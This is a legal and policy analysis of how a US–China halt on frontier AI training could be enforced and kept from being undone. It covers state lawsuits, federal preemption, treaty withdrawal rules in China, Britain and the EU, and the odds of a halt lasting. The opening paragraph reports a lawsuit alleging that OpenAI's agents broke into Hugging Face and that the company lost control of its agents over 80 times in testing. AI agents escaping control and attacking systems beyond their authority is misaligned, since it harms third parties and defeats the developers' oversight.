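State attorneys general are probably the strongest safeguard, because a president cannot dismiss them, cut their salaries or pardon violations of state law. Several are already suing AI developers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair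 competition and public nuisance.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same unfair competition law. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse Sanders's ban. Neither this suit nor California's appears to have produced a ruling yet.

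The nonprofits may have trouble showing that they were injured. They say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, but California's courts have been more receptive to such arguments. Attorney General Bonta does not have this problem, because state law authorises him to sue on the public's behalf.

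Republican officials have brought similar cases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. After Uthmeier made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, though it did not say the lawsuit was the reason. Another eight states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

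These lawsuits show that a determined state can act without the president, but they would be a poor substitute for a halt. Judges would have to decide under very general laws how much AI risk is too much, and an appeal could take years. A state statute with a numerical cap would be far easier to apply. Congress could also authorise state attorneys general to enforce the federal ban, as it has done with several consumer protection laws, although a company might argue after *Slaughter* that only the president's officials may enforce it.

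State officials have discretion too. A state that wanted data centres might be as reluctant to police an AI ban as many states were to police Prohibition. California matters most because so many developers are based there, but companies can move, as SpaceX did when it moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2024.

### When federal law overrides the states

Congress can take most of these powers away from the states, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Senate refused to override state AI laws in July 2025, but proposals to do so soon returned. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal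 AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January may be less willing to give up state laws while Trump is president.

The executive branch can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to do this. A president who had abandoned a halt might argue that a state cap interfered with foreign policy, with some precedent. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with agreements that presidents had made with European governments. A new AI deal with China that allowed larger training runs could give a president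 a similar argument against California.

A halt statute could reduce this risk by explicitly allowing states to enforce the same cap or a stricter one. AI companies would resist, since they would rather deal with one regulator than fifty, and they might demand an end to state rules in exchange for accepting any federal law. That bargain would endanger a halt, because a later president could stop enforcing the federal cap while states were still barred from imposing their own. If the halt's supporters had to accept it, they could ask for a condition restoring the states' powers whenever the federal agency missed its required inspections.

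## What ratification binds in China, Britain and the European Union

On 3 September 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in Hangzhou and gave the United Nations the documents joining their countries to the Paris Agreement. China's legislature had voted to ratify the agreement, but Congress had not voted on it, as *论国际条约的单方退出* ("On Unilateral Withdrawal from International Treaties") notes (Bu Lu, 2018). Both commitments were equally binding under international law. Under domestic law, however, Donald Trump could later withdraw the United States on his own, while China's withdrawal would have required another vote by its legislature.

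An AI halt would also depend on law outside the United States. China matters most, but Britain and the European Union would have to join fairly early, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and every factory producing the most advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML.

### How China joins and leaves treaties

China's full legislature, the National People's Congress, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets for a week or two each year. For the rest of the year, its Standing Committee of roughly 170 members does most of the legislative work. Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the foreign ministry or another department drafts an agreement and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves the draft. After signing, the State Council sends important agreements to the Standing Committee. If the committee votes to ratify, China's president must ratify the agreement,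 whereas an American president can still decline to ratify a treaty after the Senate consents.

The 1990 law requires this vote for political treaties, for agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law and for any agreement whose parties agree that it needs ratification. A halt would probably count as a political treaty, and American negotiators could make sure of the vote by insisting that the text require ratification. Less important agreements need only the State Council's approval or a record of their signing.

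The Standing Committee can act quickly on a treaty, whereas the US Senate often takes far longer. On 30 May 2025, China signed a convention creating an international mediation organisation, and ratification was on the agenda for a Standing Committee session that began 25 days later, according to NPC Observer (2025), a website that follows the legislature.

Article 19 of the 1990 law requires China to follow the same procedure to leave a treaty as to join it. This is close to the mirror rule that Harold Koh proposes for the United States. If the Standing Committee had ratified a halt, it would have to vote before China could leave.

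Bu considers it settled who decides on withdrawal but finds gaps in the procedure. The law does not specify whether the Standing Committee votes on the decision to leave or on the text of the notice. It is also unclear whether the committee would have to publish its decision, as it does when it ratifies a treaty. Publication could give the other members of a halt some warning before the notice period began, so American negotiators might ask for it.

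According to Bu, China did not start a unilateral withdrawal from any treaty between 1949 and 2018. Its 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union had lost all practical meaning by the late 1970s, but China let it run until its term ended in 1980. Bu thinks China should be less reluctant to leave treaties when its core interests require it. But for treaties on peace and security, he recommends omitting the exit clause or restricting withdrawal.

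### The Communist Party's part in the decision

The Standing Committee votes on a major treaty only after the Communist Party's leaders have decided to support it. Since January 2023, officials have had to report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), reproduced by Xinhua, places all foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". It makes a central leading body responsible for setting foreign policy and supervising how the state carries it out. Xi chairs the Party commission that fills this role.

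The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for this year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), also commits the committee to the Party's leadership at every stage of lawmaking.

The committee has occasionally resisted the government. In April 1999 a bill to replace road tolls with a fuel tax got 77 votes from a committee of 154, one short of the majority it needed. But the members approved a revised version six months later, and the dispute was only about a tax. It is hard to imagine them keeping China in a halt that Xi had decided to leave.

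Putting the halt in China's constitution would add little. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all the deputies in the National People's Congress, but the Party leadership secured them within weeks in 2018 to remove the limit of two consecutive terms for the country's president, which had been in place since 1982. State media published the proposal on 25 February, and the deputies approved it on 11 March by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Removing the equivalent limit in the United States would require 38 states to agree.

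That vote changed less than it might seem, because the presidency is largely ceremonial and the constitution never limited Xi's terms as head of the Party or the military. The Congress has amended the 1982 constitution only five times, so the text is fairly stable in practice, but in 2018 the two-thirds rule did not stop a change that the leadership wanted.

### What Chinese courts could enforce

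A treaty alone would probably not let a Chinese court punish a company for training a model above the cap. Chinese courts generally avoid applying treaties directly unless a statute requires it, according to *International Law in Chinese Courts* (2024). The main exception covers civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, such as a dispute over an international sale. Rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2023 require judges in those cases to follow a treaty when it differs from Chinese law. But judges must not apply a treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, according to Du and Yang's *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* (2024).

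China's Foreign Relations Law puts a similar limit on all treaties. Officials could cite it to keep inspectors out of a military data centre without withdrawing from the halt, much as the American chemical weapons act lets a president refuse an inspection on security grounds. Neither country could use its own law as an excuse under international law, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter.

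China would therefore need a domestic ban. The State Council could issue regulations quickly, but only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can create a crime. The Standing Committee could then withdraw from the treaty and repeal the ban at the same session.

A Chinese company or citizen could not ask a court to stop an unlawful withdrawal. China's law on suing the government excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and Chinese courts do not strike down official acts for violating the constitution.

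### Britain leaves most of it to ministers

British ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties using powers inherited from the Crown. Parliament's formal role comes from a 2010 statute, which requires ministers to lay a treaty before both houses for 21 days on which Parliament sits. They can then ratify it if neither house objects, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty*. If the House of Lords objects, ministers only have to explain why they still want to ratify. If the House of Commons objects, they must also wait another 21 sitting days.

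The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Commons object repeatedly, so in theory members could delay a treaty forever. But ministers usually have a majority in the Commons and control most of its timetable, and the act does not guarantee a debate or a vote. It also lets ministers ratify first in exceptional cases, which would help if a halt began in an emergency. The House's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an opinion article about the 2025 agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, calls Britain an international outlier for giving its legislature so little influence.

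The 2010 act does not cover leaving a treaty, which ministers can normally also do alone. But a treaty does not bind British companies until Parliament passes a statute to implement it, so a halt would need such a statute to stop training in London.

A later Parliament could repeal that statute by a simple majority. Britain has no filibuster, and the Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. Provisions in the statute itself could not reliably prevent repeal. In 2011 Parliament passed a law requiring two thirds of all members of the Commons, 434 votes, to call an early election. Boris Johnson fell short on 28 October 2019. The next day he introduced a one-page bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it within hours.

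### When British ministers need Parliament to leave

The main limit on the ministers' power to withdraw comes from *Miller*, a case about leaving the European Union. After a referendum in June 2016, the government planned to give notice of withdrawal under the EU's founding treaty without a vote in Parliament. Gina Miller and others sued.

The government argued that ministers were free to end treaties and that Parliament had ordered the referendum knowing this. The claimants replied that ministers cannot use their treaty powers to change domestic law. Since 1972 a statute had made EU law part of British law, so leaving would take away rights that people could enforce in British courts. In January 2017 the Supreme Court agreed with the claimants by eight votes to three. It also found that the referendum act had given the result no legal effect, so ministers needed a new statute.

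*Miller* required an Act of Parliament before the government could give notice of leaving the EU, and Parliament passed one within eight weeks. The ruling guaranteed a vote but did little to keep Britain in the EU, because few members of the Commons wanted to defy the referendum.

The *Miller* ruling might not protect a halt. If Parliament banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and a later government left the treaty, the ban would stay in force. Leaving would not change domestic law, so ministers could probably withdraw without Parliament's approval. *Miller* would matter more if the statute automatically adopted each new cap from the halt's technical body, because leaving would then cut off a source of British law. The 1972 act worked in much the same way for EU rules.

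A simpler protection would be for the British statute to forbid ministers to give notice without Parliament's approval. British courts have held since 1920 that ministers cannot use their inherited powers to get around a statute. A British prime minister could not claim that the clause was unconstitutional, as an American president could with a similar one. The prime minister's party could still repeal the clause if it had a majority.

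### The withdrawal that South Africa's courts reversed

In October 2016 South Africa's government told the United Nations that the country was leaving the International Criminal Court. The court had wanted South Africa to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited in 2015, and the government argued that membership interfered with its diplomacy. South Africa's constitution requires Parliament to approve most treaties but has no rule on leaving them. The government treated withdrawal as a decision it could make without Parliament, and the largest opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, sued.

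On 22 February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the notice was unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that giving notice to leave a treaty has legal consequences comparable to those of joining it, so Parliament had to approve first. This reasoning went further than *Miller*, which depended on the effect on domestic law. The government withdrew its notice on 7 March, and South Africa is still a member of the International Criminal Court.

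The result also depended on the length of the notice period. South Africa gave notice on 19 October 2016, and the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires a year's notice. With the four months that Finke recommends for an AI halt, the withdrawal would have taken effect three days before the judges ruled.

South Africa's approach is still unusual. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, by the law professors Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg, examines the rules of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013. It finds that parliaments gradually gained a say over joining treaties, while rules on leaving changed more slowly. Most of the countries still let the executive withdraw alone, but a growing minority require the legislature's approval for at least some treaties. The survey compares legal rules, so it cannot show how often a parliament has kept a country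 in a treaty that its government wanted to leave.

Governments seldom use their freedom to withdraw from treaties. Bu cites a study by the law professor Laurence Helfer, who counted 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals were from only 191 of the agreements, about 3.5 percent.

### Why one EU government could not undo a halt

The EU can join treaties in its own name, and those treaties bind both its institutions and its 27 member states. An AI halt would probably be a **mixed agreement**, which both the EU and its members join because each has authority over part of the subject. The EU regulates the market for AI and chips, while national governments keep responsibility for their own security, including military computing.

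To join, the EU would normally need the consent of the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, where national ministers vote. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Decisions on foreign and security policy usually have to be unanimous. If the treaty were a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states join, each country would also have to ratify it under its own rules, which can take years. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had delayed it, and several member states had still not ratified it eight years later. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, and governments could also apply the EU's part of a halt provisionally.

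A single government could therefore delay a halt at the beginning, but would find it much harder to undo one. For example, France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, in December 2023 because they thought it protected fossil fuels. But the EU was still a member, so the parts of the treaty within the EU's powers continued to bind them. The EU left only in June 2025, after the Council and the European Parliament approved the decision and a year's notice passed. By contrast, the five countries that left the landmine treaty could each act alone, because the EU had never joined it.

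The Energy Charter Treaty also protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. Bu notes that most bilateral investment treaties have similar **survival clauses**, lasting ten, fifteen or twenty years. A treaty halting AI development could include a clause that gave inspectors access to existing data centres for several years after a country withdrew, although a country that wanted to race would have a reason to turn them away.

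The EU's Court of Justice ranks international agreements above ordinary EU legislation. If the EU joined a halt in 2028 and passed a law in 2033 allowing larger training runs, the court could annul the new law, whereas a US court would apply the later law in the same situation. The Court of Justice reviews legislation against an agreement only when the agreement's terms are precise enough and its nature allows judges to apply it, and the court usually refuses to do so for World Trade Organization rules. A numerical cap would have a better chance of meeting these conditions than a general promise to restrain AI.

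An EU statute with no international agreement above it is less secure. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, suggested delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and industry had lobbied for more time. The Council and the Parliament agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties.

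The EU postponed central parts of its best-known AI law within two years of adopting it, though it did not repeal them. The delay did not cover the separate duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the act identifies partly by a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if Europe's training cap existed only in a statute, a broad coalition of governments that feared falling behind could loosen it about as quickly.

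### Where a US–China halt would be weakest

The table compares the four legal systems, assuming that the American halt is an Article II treaty and that each party also passes a domestic ban.

| Party | Who can decide to leave | Who can repeal the domestic ban |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, in modern practice | Both houses of Congress, normally with 60 senators, and the president |
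| China | The Standing Committee, following a decision by Party leaders | The Standing Committee, following a decision by Party leaders |
| Britain | Ministers, unless a statute or *Miller* requires Parliament's approval | A majority in the Commons, with up to about a year's delay by the Lords |
| European Union | The Council, with the European Parliament's consent | The Council and the European Parliament, after a proposal from the Commission |

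Chinese law would probably do less than American law to stop leaders who had changed their minds about a US–China halt. China's written rules for withdrawal are stricter, because they require a vote of the Standing Committee, while an American president can send the notice without a vote. But the Standing Committee takes direction from the same Party leaders who would be proposing to leave, and no court or opposition party could make them follow the procedure. The American ban would also remain in force after a president's withdrawal until Congress repealed it.

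China would not necessarily be the first to leave. A legal restraint matters only when leaders want to do what it forbids, and American leaders change more often. Since Xi took over the Party in 2012, the United States has changed president three times, and each new president reversed some of the previous one's international commitments. The United States also has a long record of leaving treaties, while Bu could find no comparable Chinese withdrawal. Beijing might reasonably see American elections as the greater danger to a halt.

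China's record on withdrawal may also be a poor guide to its compliance. In 2016 an international tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against its claims in the South China Sea. China called the ruling null and void but did not leave the convention. In 2017 its foreign ministry said the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong no longer had any practical significance. If China no longer wanted a halt, it might likewise stay in the treaty but refuse certain inspections, which would not require a vote by the Standing Committee.

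Outsiders would have little warning if Beijing changed its policy, because the Party's top leaders debate in private and publish only what they have agreed. Chinese diplomats, by contrast, can read American candidates' speeches before an election and count the senators who support a halt. A public ratification vote would still be worth asking for, since Xi would find it more embarrassing to abandon a promise he had made openly. But inspectors in Chinese data centres would give the United States much better evidence that China was keeping its promise.

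## What it would take to end a US halt under each legal form

Chinese negotiators would want to know how an American president who opposed a halt could end it, and how soon. Suppose the United States and China agree on a halt in January 2031, and a candidate who has promised to withdraw from it wins the US presidency in November 2040 and takes office on 20 January 2041. The new president's options would depend on which of five legal arrangements the United States adopted in 2031.

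The example treaty copies the MIRI draft, which caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. An exit counts as lawful only once training above the cap would break neither US law nor a binding promise to China.

### A political commitment

A new president can end a political commitment by announcement on their first afternoon in office. Nobody else has to agree, and ignoring any notice period in the text would not break the law. Companies that had stopped voluntarily could start again the same day.

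How soon developers produced a larger model would depend on how many chips they had. With 10,000 H100s, they could exceed the cap on training compute tenfold in about a month. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would take two years just to reach the cap with sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep undeclared.

### A ratified treaty with no statute

If the halt is an Article II treaty, the president could give notice on 20 January 2041, and the treaty would stop binding the United States a year later. In modern practice, neither house of Congress has to vote. With the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, the exit would take effect on 20 May 2041.

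A president who obeyed the whole withdrawal article would gain little by leaving, because the United States would first have to give up its large chip clusters. Under the draft, members would then have to presume against selling chips to the United States once it had left. A president who wanted to race China would have to break the withdrawal article.

The treaty would also do little to restrain companies during the notice year, because exceeding the cap would not be a crime without a statute. The president might instead accuse China of cheating and suspend the treaty. International law allows suspension after a material breach, normally with three months' warning, and China could hardly disprove an accusation based on secret intelligence.

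### A treaty and a criminal statute

A president cannot end a criminal ban without Congress. A repeal bill needs 218 votes in the House if every member votes, and 60 in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

Congress can move fast when the votes exist. Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, asked Congress to legalise weak beer on 13 March and signed the act on 22 March. If Congress repealed the AI ban in three weeks, American law would allow companies to train larger models from 10 February 2041, but the country's promise to China would still bind it until January 2042. The ban therefore increases the number of people who have to agree to an exit but does not delay the earliest lawful one.

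Sixty votes are hard to get in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009 and still four short of sixty, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). But several Democratic senators want to change the sixty-vote rule, and a simple majority could do so. The previous summer, Trump had pressed Republican senators to abolish the filibuster so that they could pass a voter ID bill, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes. If either party removes the sixty-vote requirement before 2041, the new president will need only 51 senators, or 50 and the vice-president.

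Lyndon Johnson was in much the same position as the president in this example. He won the 1964 election on a platform that promised to repeal section 14(b) of the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets states ban contracts that require workers to pay a union. The House passed the repeal in 1965, but opponents filibustered it in the Senate, where Democrats held 68 seats. In February 1966, 51 senators voted to end debate, fewer than the two thirds the rules required, and the section is still law.

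Mayhew's *Commonalities Surrounding Repeal Drives* lists section 14(b) of the Taft-Hartley Act, Prohibition and the Affordable Care Act as the three measures since 1900 that drew especially prominent repeal campaigns. Only the campaign against Prohibition fully succeeded, although Prohibition was the only one of the three written into the Constitution. Three cases can't establish much, but they suggest that an ordinary statute can survive a president who has promised to repeal it.

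The risk of repeal is probably highest just after a change of power. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied more than 130 years of major repeals by Congress, and LSE (2015) reports that repeals rose sharply when a united party took control after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. A party that had spent the 2030s in opposition, objecting to the halt, would fit that description. Ragusa and Birkhead's book, *Congress in Reverse*, also discusses the main recent exception, the Affordable Care Act, most of which survived in 2017 after more than fifty symbolic votes against it.

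A president without the votes could still stop enforcing the ban on the first day.

### A clause against leaving without Congress

The fourth arrangement adds a clause modelled on the NATO law. That law, as published on GovInfo, covers any presidential decision to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw". Lawfare explains that these verbs are technical terms for different ways of leaving a treaty. A halt clause with the same wording would therefore also cover a president who suspended the treaty after accusing China of cheating.

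The faster lawful route is an act of Congress, which needs the same 218 House votes and 60 Senate votes as before. One bill could approve withdrawal, repeal the criminal ban and waive any waiting period. If Congress passed it in three weeks, withdrawal would take effect in February 2042, almost thirteen months after the inauguration.

The other route, winning the votes of 67 senators, is worse for the president. A Senate vote alone could not waive a statutory duty, such as the NATO law's requirement to give Congress 180 days' notice. If a halt clause copied that requirement, the exit would slip to July 2042. The Senate vote would also leave the criminal ban in place.

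The president could instead send the notice on the first day, citing the Justice Department's 2020 opinion that Congress may not restrict withdrawal. The department had not withdrawn that opinion as of February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president also declined to enforce the halt, companies would in practice be free as quickly as under the other arrangements, but the president would be defying two laws.

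### A constitutional amendment

Suppose the country had also adopted an amendment that set a ceiling on training runs, which Congress could lower but not raise. Repealing the amendment would take 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 states. The president would also need an act of Congress to repeal the statute and approve withdrawal.

If nearly everyone wanted to end the halt, the amendment would barely delay them. The states ratified the lower voting age in about three months and the repeal of Prohibition in less than ten months, both shorter than the treaty's one-year notice period. Presidents take office in odd-numbered years, when every state legislature normally meets, so the states could start ratifying a repeal at once.

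But repealing the amendment would take very broad support, because thirteen states could keep it in force for as long as they liked. A president with 60 senators and a House majority could lawfully end any of the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must agree to a lawful exit | Votes | Shortest lawful exit | Quickest way around the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | President | None | Same day | Not needed |
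| Treaty alone | President | None, in modern practice | 12 months | Let companies train during the notice year |
| Treaty and criminal statute | President and both houses | 218 and 60 | 12 months | Stop enforcing the ban |
| The same, with a withdrawal clause | President and both houses | 218 and 60 | Almost 13 months | Send notice anyway and stop enforcing the ban |
| The same, with an amendment | President, both houses and the states | 290, 67 and 38 states | Almost 13 months | Send notice anyway and stop enforcing the ban |

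(The 60 falls to 51 if the Senate abolishes the filibuster.)

A president could start any of the routes in the last column on inauguration day, because every arrangement relies on the executive branch to enforce it. The legal layers make those routes riskier for the companies that would have to pay to train larger models. A company that trained a larger model in 2041 would face no penalty from the next administration under the treaty alone, but its executives could go to prison under the other three binding arrangements.

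Limits on hardware would delay even a president who ignored the law. The MIRI draft would let the agreement's governing council cap annual production of AI chips, so that a country leaving the agreement would need longer to build superintelligence. If that cap had applied since 2031, the president would take office with fewer chips available for restarting AI development, whatever the Justice Department decided.

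### The odds over eight presidential terms

Over thirty-two years, or eight presidential terms, even a small risk in each term adds up. If the chance that the United States leaves in any one term is *r*, the chance that it stays for all eight is:

chance of survival = (1 − *r*)⁸

| Risk of American exit in each term | Chance of lasting eight terms | If China is equally likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
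| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% |

These risks are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an agreement like this. For the halt to have an 80 percent chance of lasting, the risk that the United States leaves would have to be below about 2.8 percent a term. The last column assumes that the halt ends if either country leaves and that the two decide independently. Each country's risk would then have to be below about 1.4 percent a term for the same 80 percent chance.

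Nyarko's survival curves provide a rough check. If the risk of ending is spread evenly over the thirty years, it is about 2 percent a term for a typical treaty and 6.6 percent for an executive agreement. At those rates, 85 percent of treaties and 58 percent of executive agreements would last eight terms. A halt would probably be less durable than either, because few agreements in the sample cost a large industry as much as a halt would.

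The risk to a halt depends on the chance that a president wants to leave and the chance that such a president succeeds. Suppose a third of presidential terms go to someone who wants to end the halt. Under a political commitment they all succeed, and the halt has about a 4 percent chance of lasting eight terms. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the law would have to stop about eleven of every twelve attempts. If only one term in ten went to an opponent, stopping nearly three in four attempts would be enough. No American law has a record of stopping eleven presidents out of twelve, so a halt that lasted for decades would also need most presidents to support it.

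The formula assumes that the risk in each term is independent of the others, which is unrealistic. A president may serve twice, a halt that has survived for twenty years may have gained defenders, and public opinion carries over from one term to the next. Suppose the halt is equally likely to prove popular, with a 1 percent risk of being ended in each term, or unpopular, with a 39 percent risk. The average risk is 20 percent, but the chance of lasting eight terms is 47 percent instead of the 17 percent the formula gives, because a popular halt would probably survive all eight.

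The calculation also leaves out non-enforcement, so it overstates how long a halt would work. The United States could remain a member for all thirty-two years but let its companies train any model they wanted for four of them.

### Which layer adds the most protection

A non-binding political commitment is the weakest arrangement and the easiest to adopt, and presidents increasingly choose it. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that non-binding deals are overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. Without a deliberate effort in Congress, a halt would probably remain a political commitment.

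Turning that commitment into a treaty takes 67 senators. The treaty adds a year's notice before withdrawal, a binding promise to China and whatever political weight the vote carries. A criminal statute is the layer that adds the most delay relative to the difficulty of passing it. It takes 60 senators and a House majority to pass, and 41 senators can then block its repeal, perhaps for decades.

The withdrawal clause is easier still to pass if it goes into the same bill, because the bill needs no extra votes. The president who negotiated the halt would have to sign a limit on presidential power, but Biden did so for NATO. The clause would delay the end of a halt less than the statute would, because a president might ignore it, but it would give Congress a much better case in court.

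A constitutional amendment is the hardest legal form to adopt and to remove. It would add the most protection if the Senate abolished the filibuster, because 51 senators could then vote to repeal the statute but would still be 16 short of the 67 needed to propose a repealing amendment.

### Statute first or treaty first

If the Senate took as long to approve a halt treaty as it took to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty submitted in January 2031 would win approval in mid-2034. With no statute in place, a president elected in 2032 could abandon the treaty before the Senate voted, and companies could train larger models in the meantime. If Congress had already passed the ban as a statute, that president would need 60 senators to repeal the ban.

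If Congress passed the statute first, the ban would also remain law even if a treaty fell short of 67 votes in the Senate. Senators who had already voted to restrict American companies would have less reason to reject a treaty that placed the same restrictions on Chinese ones. The Senate similarly approved the Kigali Amendment after Congress had passed the AIM Act.

The main objection is that the United States would give up a bargaining advantage by stopping its own companies before China had promised anything binding. Congress could reduce this problem by making the ban depend on a comparable Chinese one, or by letting it expire after two years unless China had joined the treaty. With an expiry date, though, a president opposed to the halt could delay the treaty until the ban expired.

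Putting the treaty first would keep that advantage and give Congress a finished text to implement. The danger is a delay after ratification, like the three-year gap that followed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate could prevent this by approving the treaty on condition that the president not ratify it until Congress had passed the ban, as it did with the Genocide Convention in February 1986. Congress passed the necessary act in October 1988, and the United States ratified that November. A halt could not wait almost three years while companies kept training, so the two governments would need a political commitment to cover the period before ratification.

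The safest order is probably a political commitment within weeks, then a statute containing the withdrawal clause, and then the treaty. The commitment would have to last only until Congress acted, and the statute would protect the halt while the Senate debated the treaty. Negotiators would need to settle the treaty's main terms before Congress voted on the statute, so that the statute's clause and ban matched the final text. A constitutional amendment could wait until the halt had been in force for some years, when state legislators would have a better idea of what the country was giving up.
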